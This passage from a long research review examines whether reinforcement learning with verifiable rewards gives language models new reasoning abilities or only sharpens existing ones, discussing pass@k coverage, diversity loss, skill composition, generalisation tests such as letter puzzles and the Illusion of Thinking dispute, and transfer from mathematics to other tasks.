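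Lucky guessing probably explains a good part of the crossing on AIME at very large k. It explains much less in programming, where the curves also crossed even though a lucky guess will hardly ever pass a full set of unit tests. Yue and colleagues had also removed the 12 AIME 2024 problems that the base model could sometimes guess without any reasoning, and the remaining 18 showed a similar pattern for a 7-billion-parameter model. The judge is another source of uncertainty. It assessed whether the reasoning was complete as well as accurate, so a model that writes fuller explanations might score better without reasoning better. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand and found them reliable, but they acknowledge that it makes mistakes.

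### Longer training and lost diversity

Another reply, made in *ProRL* (2025) by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, is that the training runs were too short. As Wen and colleagues summarise it, earlier runs may have covered only one subject and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. Liu and colleagues reported new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training, but also some loss on pass@k.

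Longer training alone doesn't seem to help. Yue and colleagues kept training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the same 2,000 Omni-MATH problems and tested it along the way.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

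The first 150 steps raised the score on new problems by 15 points and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised the score by only 3 points and lowered coverage by more than 4. This doesn't refute *ProRL*, which argues for a wider range of problems as well as more steps, but it means the variety of problems probably matters more than the number of steps.

The trained model also loses diversity, meaning that it tries fewer different approaches to a problem. Training makes the model more confident in each token and therefore less random, but this only partly explains its lower coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied, token by token, as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

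Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trace the loss to the problems on which training spends its effort. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably somewhere near 1/8, and then pass@256 is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256}\approx 1$$

Once a model reliably solves a training problem within 256 attempts, more training on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256. Each further update still concentrates the model's outputs on the solutions it already favours. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set, and the share of problems it solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2%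 to 70.6%.

So a fall in the total number of solvable problems doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solved, which hid the gains. Chance produces some of this movement in both directions. A problem can go from no successes in 256 attempts to one even if the model hasn't changed, because a lone success has a 50% chance of falling in the later batch. Chen and colleagues calculate that a problem needs at least five successes in the later batch before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

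Chen and colleagues also trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Standard GRPO gets no training signal from such problems, so they gave wrong answers a reward of −1, which made the sampled wrong answers less likely with each update. None of these updates reinforced a correct solution. The model seems to have stopped repeating its most common mistakes and so tried other approaches, rather than learned a new one. It could also already solve many of the problems before this training, given enough attempts. A problem with a pass@256 of 99% still has an 87% chance of producing eight failures in a row.

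Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a training method that concentrates on problems the model rarely solves and skips those it solves in at least four of eight attempts. The method also gives successes less weight than failures, and this change alone recovers part of the lost diversity. The table compares the method with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Test | Base, pass@1 | New method, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | REINFORCE, pass@256 | New method, pass@256 |
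|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the 10-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems. On the other three tests, the new method keeps the base model's coverage but doesn't noticeably extend it. A model can therefore become much more accurate on the first attempt without losing coverage. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found seems to come from how people usually run RLVR, not from reinforcement learning itself.

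### Building new skills out of old ones

A model might also learn something new by combining things it can already do. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, argues that RLVR teaches models to compose existing skills in ways that the base model can't. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), by Wang, Li and colleagues, examines how this could happen.

Their explanation relies mostly on multiplying probabilities. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Each step is only a little over twice as reliable, but the model solves the whole problem about 70 times as often.

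To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four small systems of symbolic arithmetic that models are unlikely to have been trained on before. In one of them, an element is three letters, each standing for a number from 0 to 25, and combining two elements means adding them letter by letter, starting again from A after Z. So A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of about 3 to 12 billion parameters only on single operations, using 12,800 examples, then tested them on 800 problems that each chained two to five operations.

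Of the chained problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became reliably solvable, which Wang and colleagues define as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on these problems was about 60%. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps also predicted its accuracy on whole problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability, but whether it is one depends on the number of attempts. A problem with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of being solved at least once in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000, so some of the problems they class as impossible would count as solvable with the budgets Yue and colleagues used on AIME. Rewards also started near zero on the single operations, and some of the early progress may have been the models getting used to an unfamiliar notation. I don't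 think either point makes the result trivial, since a user would certainly notice a change from almost never to 60%. But the models could evidently chain operations without any training in chaining, so RLVR improved the reliability of the single operations. This sharpening of individual steps looks like a new skill when success is measured on whole problems.

Llama and Gemma also got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, while Qwen mostly avoided this. Training maximises the average reward, so it does not specifically preserve skills that only a few problems need.

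Composition doesn't always work out this well. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, studied an idealised model that has a fixed set of skills and must learn which one to use at each step, when the only feedback is whether the final answer passes. The outcome depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{answer passes}\mid\text{model uses the skill at this step})}{P(\text{answer passes}\mid\text{model doesn't use it})}$$

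Training makes the skill more likely at that step if ρ is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose the correct first step leads to a passing answer 3% of the time and the alternatives do so 1% of the time. Then ρ is 3, and training reinforces the correct step. But a weak model may make so many mistakes after the correct first step that it passes only 1% of the time, while a crude shortcut passes 2% of the time. Then ρ is about 0.5, and training moves the model away from the method it needs. Barzilai and colleagues proved that if correct steps have a clear advantage throughout, the model learns the right sequence in a number of training rounds that grows with the square of the sequence's length. Without that advantage, learning can take exponentially long or settle on a worse method. Whether RLVR can teach a combination of skills therefore depends on how good the base model already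 is. Their mathematical model assumes that elementary skills stay fixed, so it can't be used to determine whether RLVR creates new ones.

When a model never succeeds by itself, developers can train it with help from a stronger model, the teacher. A curriculum might start with problems for which the teacher has written most of the solution, then remove more and more of that help until the student works alone. The student may well learn to solve problems that its base model could not. But it has also seen the teacher's solutions, and imitation alone can widen coverage, as distillation from R1 did. To find out what reinforcement learning added, researchers would need to train a second copy of the student to imitate the same solutions without reinforcement learning. If this copy solves the same problems, the new skill came from the teacher.

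### Thirteen snapshots of a small model

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, through training. They tested it on GSM8K at 13 points between steps 200 and 2,600. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that RLVR sharpened knowledge the model already had.

If reinforcement learning only sharpened existing skills, pass@256 would stay level or fall, so a rise is at most weak evidence against pure sharpening. Bangera and Gupta measured pass@256 on 128 problems, and the rise from 94.5% to 96.9% is a difference of three problems (121 to 124), which could easily be chance. Their first snapshot also comes from step 200, after reinforcement learning had begun, so the high starting figure can't establish what the model could do beforehand.

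The other half of their argument concerns the model's internal activity. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the numbers inside the network. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the main probe scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 points, with no clear trend. A similar probe could tell early snapshots from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance on the reasoning steps. That fits the idea that training mostly changed how the model commits to an answer. The data are compatible with sharpening, but they don't show that sharpening is all that happened. Recognising a wrong sum is a small part of reasoning, and a model could learn a better way to set up word problems while its sensitivity to arithmetic slips stayed the same. Pass@1 also improved by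 only 3.3 points, so there may have been little internal change to find.

### What sharpening is worth and where it stops

In the two-problem example, sharpening raised the average success rate on a single attempt from 6% to 45%. Someone using the base model would need 22 attempts at problem A to match the trained model's 90%, and would then have to work out which answer was correct. A programmer can do that with a good set of tests, but someone asking for a legal or medical judgement usually can't. Taking the most common answer fails if the base model makes one particular mistake more than 10% of the time.

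Reinforcement learning could also still make existing skills much more reliable. Yue and colleagues report that on the new Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 after training with the best of the six algorithms was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

Sharpening has a limit because RLVR can reinforce a correct solution only after the model has produced one. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and training samples it eight times on each of 20 passes, the chance of sampling even one correct solution is about 1 in 6,000. Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with programs that learned Go from scratch through reinforcement learning and kept improving past human level. A language model chooses among vastly more possible sequences than a Go program does, so it depends on its earlier training to keep its attempts sensible. That training also makes it unlikely to try anything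 very different.

The limit can move during training, however. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, eight attempts at the five-step problem have about a 2% chance of producing a success. At 70% per step, the chance is 77%, so the model can learn from a problem that used to give it almost no feedback. Repeating this over gradually harder problems could enable a model to solve problems far beyond those it could solve at the start. It won't help with a problem that needs an idea the model practically never has, because the success rate stays close to zero even if every other step is perfect.

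### What is unknown about frontier training

These findings come from small controlled training runs. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps, Chen and colleagues for 140, and Yue and colleagues for up to 450 on a set of 2,000 problems. Frontier developers use far more reinforcement learning, on many more kinds of problem, often with tools and feedback over many turns. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale training would eventually beat the base model at large k, and they name interaction over many turns as a promising way to achieve this.

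The small experiments give mixed evidence about whether reinforcement learning teaches frontier models new skills. Long training on a narrow set of problems lowered coverage, and a frontier run might do the same. But developers who keep adding harder problems may get the compounding effect instead, and they may have found ways to preserve diversity. Their models might also have learned some skills by imitating other models or human experts, in which case even a before-and-after comparison wouldn't isolate what reinforcement learning contributed. When a frontier model solves an open mathematical problem, nobody outside the company can check whether its base model would have found the proof in ten thousand attempts. Testing for new skills would require access to both versions of the model, a set of new problems, and enough computing power to sample each problem thousands of times.

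## Do the gains survive when problems change in form, length or difficulty?

A model that has become more reliable on its training problems may have learned a method that works well beyond them, or a routine that works only on problems that closely resemble them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that models learn such a routine. They trained models from scratch on letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what each model had seen.

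### Letter puzzles

The puzzles use two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Each problem gives a string and the operations to apply, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. For APPL with F1 and then F2, it should write NCCY and answer CCYN.

Zhao and colleagues counted an output as an exact match only if the steps and the answer were both right. Models scored 100% on combinations of operations from their training data, 0.01% on a new combination of familiar operations, and 0% when the test included an operation they had never seen. One model had trained only on F1, which shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, followed by F2, which moves the first letter to the end. When asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC, but then applied F2 and answered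 HFCU. The right answer is HUSP, because applying F1 twice restores the original letters.

Some models gave the right answer with the wrong steps. F1 and F2 produce the same result in either order, so a model trained on one order got 100% of the answers right on problems with the other. Its exact match was 0% because it wrote the steps it had learned in training. When Zhao and colleagues added an operation that reverses the string, for which order does matter, models trained on one order got no answers right on the other.

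Changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings had no exact matches on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five-letter string IGLLQ, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps also failed when the number changed. Exact match overstates these failures, since outputs for five-letter strings needed corrections to only about 18% of their length. Performance on new lengths improved when the training text included a range of lengths.

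To test format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the prompt. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more of it, and insertions reduced it most. Changes to the letters and operations mattered much more than changes to the rest of the prompt. But changing the letters or operations is hardly a change of format, because it gives the model a different problem to solve, as when a deletion turns APPL into APL.

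A little more training, with about 15 new examples in every 100,000, was generally enough for the models to handle operations they had failed on. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens what counts as familiar. Their results on unfamiliar strings support this view, because extra examples helped only when they closely resembled the test strings. Still, the fast recovery on new operations suggests that the models had already learned much of what they needed.

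### Could any learner have passed?

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical bound on how much error to expect when test problems differ from training problems:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here R_test is the expected error on test problems, R̂_train is the average error on n training problems, B is the largest possible error, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of problems.

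This bound isn't specific to chain of thought or even to language models. It is also only an upper limit. Four-letter and five-letter strings never overlap, so Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, although the error can't exceed B. A short program that applied both operations perfectly would satisfy the same bound. The last term also has a technical problem, because the proof treats the model as fixed before the training problems are drawn, but training fits the model to those problems.

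The bound from Liang and colleagues, described earlier, is more informative because it adds up the errors on individual steps. In their experiments with symbolic tasks, models trained to write steps generalised from shorter chains to longer ones. So the failures on letter puzzles are probably due more to their training data than to any general limit on written steps.

The training data made some of the tests impossible. A model that has never seen F1 can't know what the label means, and neither could a person, so the 0% score on new operations is little evidence about reasoning. New combinations are a fairer test, but two operations allow only four pairs. Models tested on F1 followed by F1 had trained on the other three pairs, where F2 always came second if F1 came first. A model could therefore fit the training data perfectly by ignoring the second label whenever it saw F1 first. The experiment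 shows that the models learned this shortcut or something like it. A test with dozens of operations and hundreds of training combinations would make such shortcuts much harder to use. In the symbolic-arithmetic experiments described in the previous section, language models trained only on single operations did learn to chain several of them.

Most of the letter-puzzle models were also small. Of the 12 that Zhao and colleagues list, eight have 60 million parameters or fewer, and the largest have 3 billion. To check whether size explained the results, they fine-tuned two much larger pretrained models on the same puzzles.

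| Exact match | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Test with new operations | 0% | 0% |
| Two steps, as in training | 100% | 100% |
| One step | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps | 0% | 0.26% |
| Familiar problems with 5% noise | 32.30% | 9.96% |

Small size and a lack of language training therefore can't be the whole explanation. But each of these models was trained for 24,000 updates on batches of 128, or about three million examples in one rigid format. Training this heavy and narrow could easily override more general abilities. It was also supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given outputs, with no reinforcement learning. The results are good evidence that narrow imitation generalises badly, but much weaker evidence about a reasoning mode. A more direct test of that would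 be to explain the operations in words to an unmodified Qwen3-14B and let it think.

### Training on the test set

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Chen and colleagues of the previous section, did study reinforcement learning in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. Benchmarks usually have a training split for developers to use and a test split to hold back. The researchers trained one copy of a model on the training split and another on the test split, then tested both on the test split. They argue that if training on the test problems gives no advantage, the benchmark can no longer distinguish a model that generalises from one that matches patterns.

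These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH, GSM8K and HeadQA, a set of Spanish medical exam questions.

| Training method and split | MATH | GSM8K | HeadQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.80% | 88.40% | 52.24% |
| Reinforcement learning, training split | 74.04% | 91.72% | 75.20% |
| Reinforcement learning, test split | 74.00% | 91.87% | 75.60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, training split | 23.60% | 19.71% | 12.80% |
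| Supervised fine-tuning, test split | 64.20% | 79.04% | 52.24% |

With reinforcement learning, the choice of training split made almost no difference. The gap between splits was also small for Llama-3-8B, for DAPO (a variant of GRPO), and for questions about medicine and logic. Supervised fine-tuning produced a large gap.

On its own, the vanishing gap could mean either that the test problems are too similar to the training problems, as Chen and colleagues infer, or that the model generalises well. A model that had learned a completely general method would have no gap, however difficult or varied the benchmark was.

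Reinforcement learning is also a poor way to memorise answers, because the model can't learn an answer from a test problem it never solves. The gains needed little data too, as the model reached 73.64% with a tenth of MATH's training split. This is consistent with sharpening, which could easily carry over from the training split to the test split.

The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is weaker than it looks, because on MATH and GSM8K both supervised models did worse than the model with no further training. The training examples gave questions and answers without worked steps, so the model probably learned to skip its chain of thought. When Chen and colleagues added steps written by a stronger model, the score after training on MATH's training split rose from 23.6% to 42.0%, still far below the 68.8% scored before fine-tuning. The HeadQA figures may also contain a copying error, because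 for both model sizes tested, the score after supervised training on the test split is identical to the untrained score to two decimal places.

The experiment does show that memorised test answers didn't produce the gains from reinforcement learning in these runs. Chen and colleagues had to change the problems to find out how far those gains extended.

### Harder and less familiar problems

They first used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, and trained a separate model on each level. They then tested the models on a new set with equal numbers of problems from every level. The table gives scores on the hardest level.

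| Trained on | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Level 1 (easiest) | 32.5% | 50.0% |
| Level 2 | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| Level 3 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Level 4 | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on hard problems helps with easy ones but not the reverse. But the smaller model's score on the hardest problems rose by 10 points after training on the easiest ones, and doubled after training on level 3. Hardly any of the larger model's differences mean much, because scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 problems per level, so its best gain amounts to two problems. Chen and colleagues also chose which saved version of each model to report by its accuracy on this same test set, which probably raised the trained models' scores.

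The distribution test varied the subject matter. Chen and colleagues used a language model to convert 44,785 problems into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and trained models on 2,000 problems from a small region of the resulting space. They sorted the remaining problems into five groups by distance from that region and tested 80 from each. Compared with the untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B gained 7.25 points on the closest group and 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25 on the next three, but lost 2.5 on the most distant. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.25 points on the closest group and lost 3.75 on the most distant.

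The decline is more convincing than the final loss. Five unrelated numbers would fall in strict order only once in 120 tries, and both models show the pattern, though they were tested on the same problems. The final loss is 2.5 points on 80 problems. If the trained and untrained models disagreed on just one problem in ten, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points, which is larger than the loss. So the evidence suggests that gains from narrow training fade with distance, but not that they turn into harm. Distance here measures how similar two problems are in meaning, so problems that need the same method can still count as far apart.

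In the last test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote maths problems to include a false premise, such as an order of operations in which addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. Under that rule, (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0 is 3 × (0 − 2) divided by −2, which gives 3. The trained model multiplied first and answered 1. Another problem required adding (2 + 1) and (1 + 1), instead of multiplying them, to find the number of divisors of 12, but the model multiplied them.

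Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. Chen and colleagues call this definitive evidence of pattern-matching, but the larger model still applied the false rule correctly in about two fifths of cases. Some of the drop may also come from faulty problems, since people who checked 50 of them judged about 5% unsolvable and 7% ambiguous. The untrained models didn't take this test, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning affected how rigid the models are.

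### Altered versions of familiar problems

Earlier tests made smaller changes. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned GSM8K questions into templates and varied the names and numbers. They also added irrelevant remarks. One question asks how many kiwis someone picked and mentions that five were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. These remarks lowered the score of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by about 17 points and that of GPT-4o, an ordinary model, by about 32.

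A drop on altered problems therefore doesn't mean that the gain from reasoning has disappeared. The distracting material lowered the reasoning model's score, but less than the ordinary model's, so the reasoning model's lead grew. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in more than their reasoning training. Many discussions of such tests cover the drop but not the change in the lead.

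*MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, made a more demanding change, editing difficult MATH problems so that the wording stayed close to the original but the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. Models that recognise a problem and apply the usual method would fail in this way, but the edited problems can also be harder. All of these models are long out of date as of late 2026, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

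*OMEGA* (2025), by Sun and colleagues, trained Qwen models with reinforcement learning to test three kinds of change in problems separately. The models improved clearly on harder problems of a familiar type, much less on problems that required combining skills they had learned separately, and hardly at all on problems that required a new approach. This matches the evidence on sharpening from the previous section.

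### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, probably the best-known sceptical paper about reasoning models. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

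"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of increasing size, and compared the first two with similar models that didn't use a long chain of thought. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for all of them. The reasoning models also began to write less as the puzzles approached that size, although they were still below their token limits. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the collapse.

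Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. He later said he had written it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections deserve an answer.

One objection is that some puzzles had no solution. The River Crossing puzzle cannot be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple researchers counted these cases as failures. The objection is correct, and it invalidates the results for those larger puzzles.

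The other explanation is that the models ran out of tokens. A tower of n disks needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. At ten tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, which is over the 64,000-token limit. Failures at 13 disks or more therefore shouldn't count against the models. But their accuracy had already collapsed by about ten disks, where the list takes only about 10,000 tokens. The limit may have led the models to stop early, but it can't have prevented them from writing the full answer at that size.

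Accuracy can also fall steeply without a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of listing every move correctly is 77% with eight disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. Small errors can therefore explain much of a collapse on long puzzles, but not why Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Hanoi puzzles of 31 moves and failed at River Crossing puzzles of 11, or why the models wrote less when the puzzles got harder. The Apple researchers suggest that examples of River Crossing are rarer in training data. If that explains the failure, familiarity mattered more than length there.

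Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and they did so correctly. The models evidently knew the procedure, which appears in many textbooks, but the original question was whether they could carry it out.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues retested the puzzles later in 2025 in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, and their results partly support both sides. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, reasoning models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. But the models still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages to avoid the output limit.

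Sébastien Bubeck's claim that the problem disappeared with GPT-5.5 is plausible, since later models are much stronger at long tasks, but it needs an independent check. This would be easy to run, because a program can generate the puzzles and verify every move. The test should use only solvable puzzles, give the model enough room to write out its answer, and prevent it from running code. It should also include unfamiliar puzzles with the same structure, because the four originals have been famous since 2025 and developers may have trained models on them.

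### From short chains to long ones

Reinforcement learning can produce a method that works on longer problems than those in training, if the training data are suitable. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a simple task in which the model sees two chains of linked points, mixed together, and a starting point. It must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. The reward depends only on the final answer.

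Problems that start near the end of a chain are essential for training. Suppose an untrained model moves at random from point to point, with a 10% chance of jumping to the other chain at each step. The chance that it is on the right chain is 90% after one step but only 50.6% after 20, so on long problems the reward is close to random and carries almost no information about which steps were good. On short problems, a step in the right direction clearly raises the chance of a reward, and the model can use what it learns there on long problems too.

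Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to follow a chain step by step if its training includes enough short problems. The learning time grows with the square of the chain's length, and the learned method works on chains of any starting distance. They also proved that if every training problem is long, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

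They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which each variable may depend on others, such as a = 4, b = a + 3 and c = 2b. They tested it only on problems at level 15, the hardest.

| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on levels 1 to 10 never saw a problem as hard as those in the test, yet it did far better than the model trained only on problems of that difficulty. There is less evidence from a model pretrained on the same kind of problem, but it showed the same pattern, scoring 78.7% at level 20 after training on levels 1 to 17 and 43.2% after training on level 20 alone. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also showed this pattern.

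This is one of the clearest cases of reinforcement learning producing a gain that survives a change in difficulty, but it has limits. Training only on very simple problems did not carry over to the hardest ones, so the data needed a range of difficulty. The extension from level 10 to level 15 is moderate, and the longer problems require more of the same steps, not new kinds of step. The theory also predicts a worse result than the observed 52.9%, which is far from learning nothing.

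This is compatible with the finding of Chen and colleagues that hard training problems work best, because their 3-billion-parameter model already solved 22.5% of the hardest problems before they trained it, so it could learn from them directly. Simple problems matter most when the hard ones would otherwise give the model almost no reward.

### Learning a good method and then dropping it

A model can also learn a method that would work on harder problems and then fail to use it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function and an output, and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. They trained the model on 18 functions and tested it on six others.

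Suppose a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 3142. One way to find an input is to work backwards through the digits. The first must be 3 or 8, the second 1 or 6, and so on. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess whole inputs and check them. A random four-digit guess has a 1 in 625 chance of being correct, so guessing is slow but possible. With ten digits the chance is about one in ten million, while derivation needs only six more short steps.

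On new functions with outputs of the familiar length, the trained model reached about 90% accuracy and used derivation 85% of the time. When Pang and Wang asked for three to six answers instead of two, accuracy stayed above 80%. On the three harder tests, which used longer outputs or functions that change the length of the string, the model used derivation less than half the time. Accuracy on the length-changing functions was 6%. In most failures, the model kept guessing until it ran out of tokens.

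This failure differs from the one in the letter puzzles because the model had a suitable method and had used it successfully on functions it had never seen, but switched to a worse one when the problems became harder. Pang and Wang could predict which method it would use from its internal activity before it wrote the first word of its chain of thought. The model seems to have settled on guessing before it began to analyse the function.

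The remedy was to mix in an equal number of problems with only one correct answer. These problems were less like the test, which asked for several answers, and they weren't clearly harder. Accuracy on familiar problems hardly changed, but on the harder tests the model used derivation almost twice as often and was much more accurate. Pang and Wang's explanation is that deriving a digit rules out most candidates at once, while a wrong guess rules out only one. Lucky guesses are rarer when a problem has a single answer, so the reward favours derivation more strongly.

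Two more experiments fit this explanation. Cutting the training token limit from 8,000 to 5,000 made derivation more common, and so did adding constraints that ruled out some answers. The labels are fairly coarse, because an AI judge sorted the chains of thought and counted anything other than pure guessing as derivation.

Choosing the right method wasn't enough either. When the training data had three single-answer problems for every problem with several answers, the model used derivation most often, but it was less accurate than when the two types were equally common. It had less training in finding several distinct answers, and it made more mistakes in carrying out the method, such as errors in modular arithmetic.

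## Do gains in mathematics and code carry over to other subjects and to real work?

The altered problems in the previous section mostly stayed within the subject the model had trained on. Developers train models heavily on mathematics because its answers are easy to check, but many users want help with medicine, contracts or software projects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* to see how far gains in mathematics extend to other tasks. They sorted their tests into three groups.

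| Group | Tests |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OlympiadBench |
| Other reasoning | LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), ACPBench (planning), HeadQA (medical exams) |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA (conversation about a passage), IFEval (following exact instructions), HaluEval (spotting invented facts), MC-TACO (common sense about time) |

To score transfer, they took each test's relative gain over the starting model, averaged the gains within a group, and divided by the average for mathematics:

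$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100\times\frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{math}}},\qquad \Delta_g=\frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b\in B_g}\frac{\text{new}_b-\text{old}_b}{\text{old}_b}$$

Here B_g is the set of tests in group g. A rise from 40% to 50% is a relative gain of 25%. A transferability index (TI) of 100 means the group gained as much as mathematics in relative terms, and a negative TI means the model got worse on that group.

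Of the 15 models in Huan and colleagues' detailed results, 14 improved on other kinds of reasoning, but only five improved on non-reasoning tests. The paper's conclusion that most models failed to transfer their gains in mathematics is therefore true only of the non-reasoning tests. Still, for nine of the 15 models, the relative gain in other kinds of reasoning was only 10% to 34% of the relative gain in mathematics.

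A model's training method predicted its results better than its size or family did. All nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning, mostly by imitating worked solutions, got worse on the non-reasoning tests. Five of the six trained with reinforcement learning improved.

### The same problems, two kinds of training

Those models also differed in their training data, so Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct final answers. Another learned to imitate chains of thought from the larger Qwen3-32B, using only those that ended in a correct answer.

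| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| ACPBench | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| HaluEval | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |
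| CoQA | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

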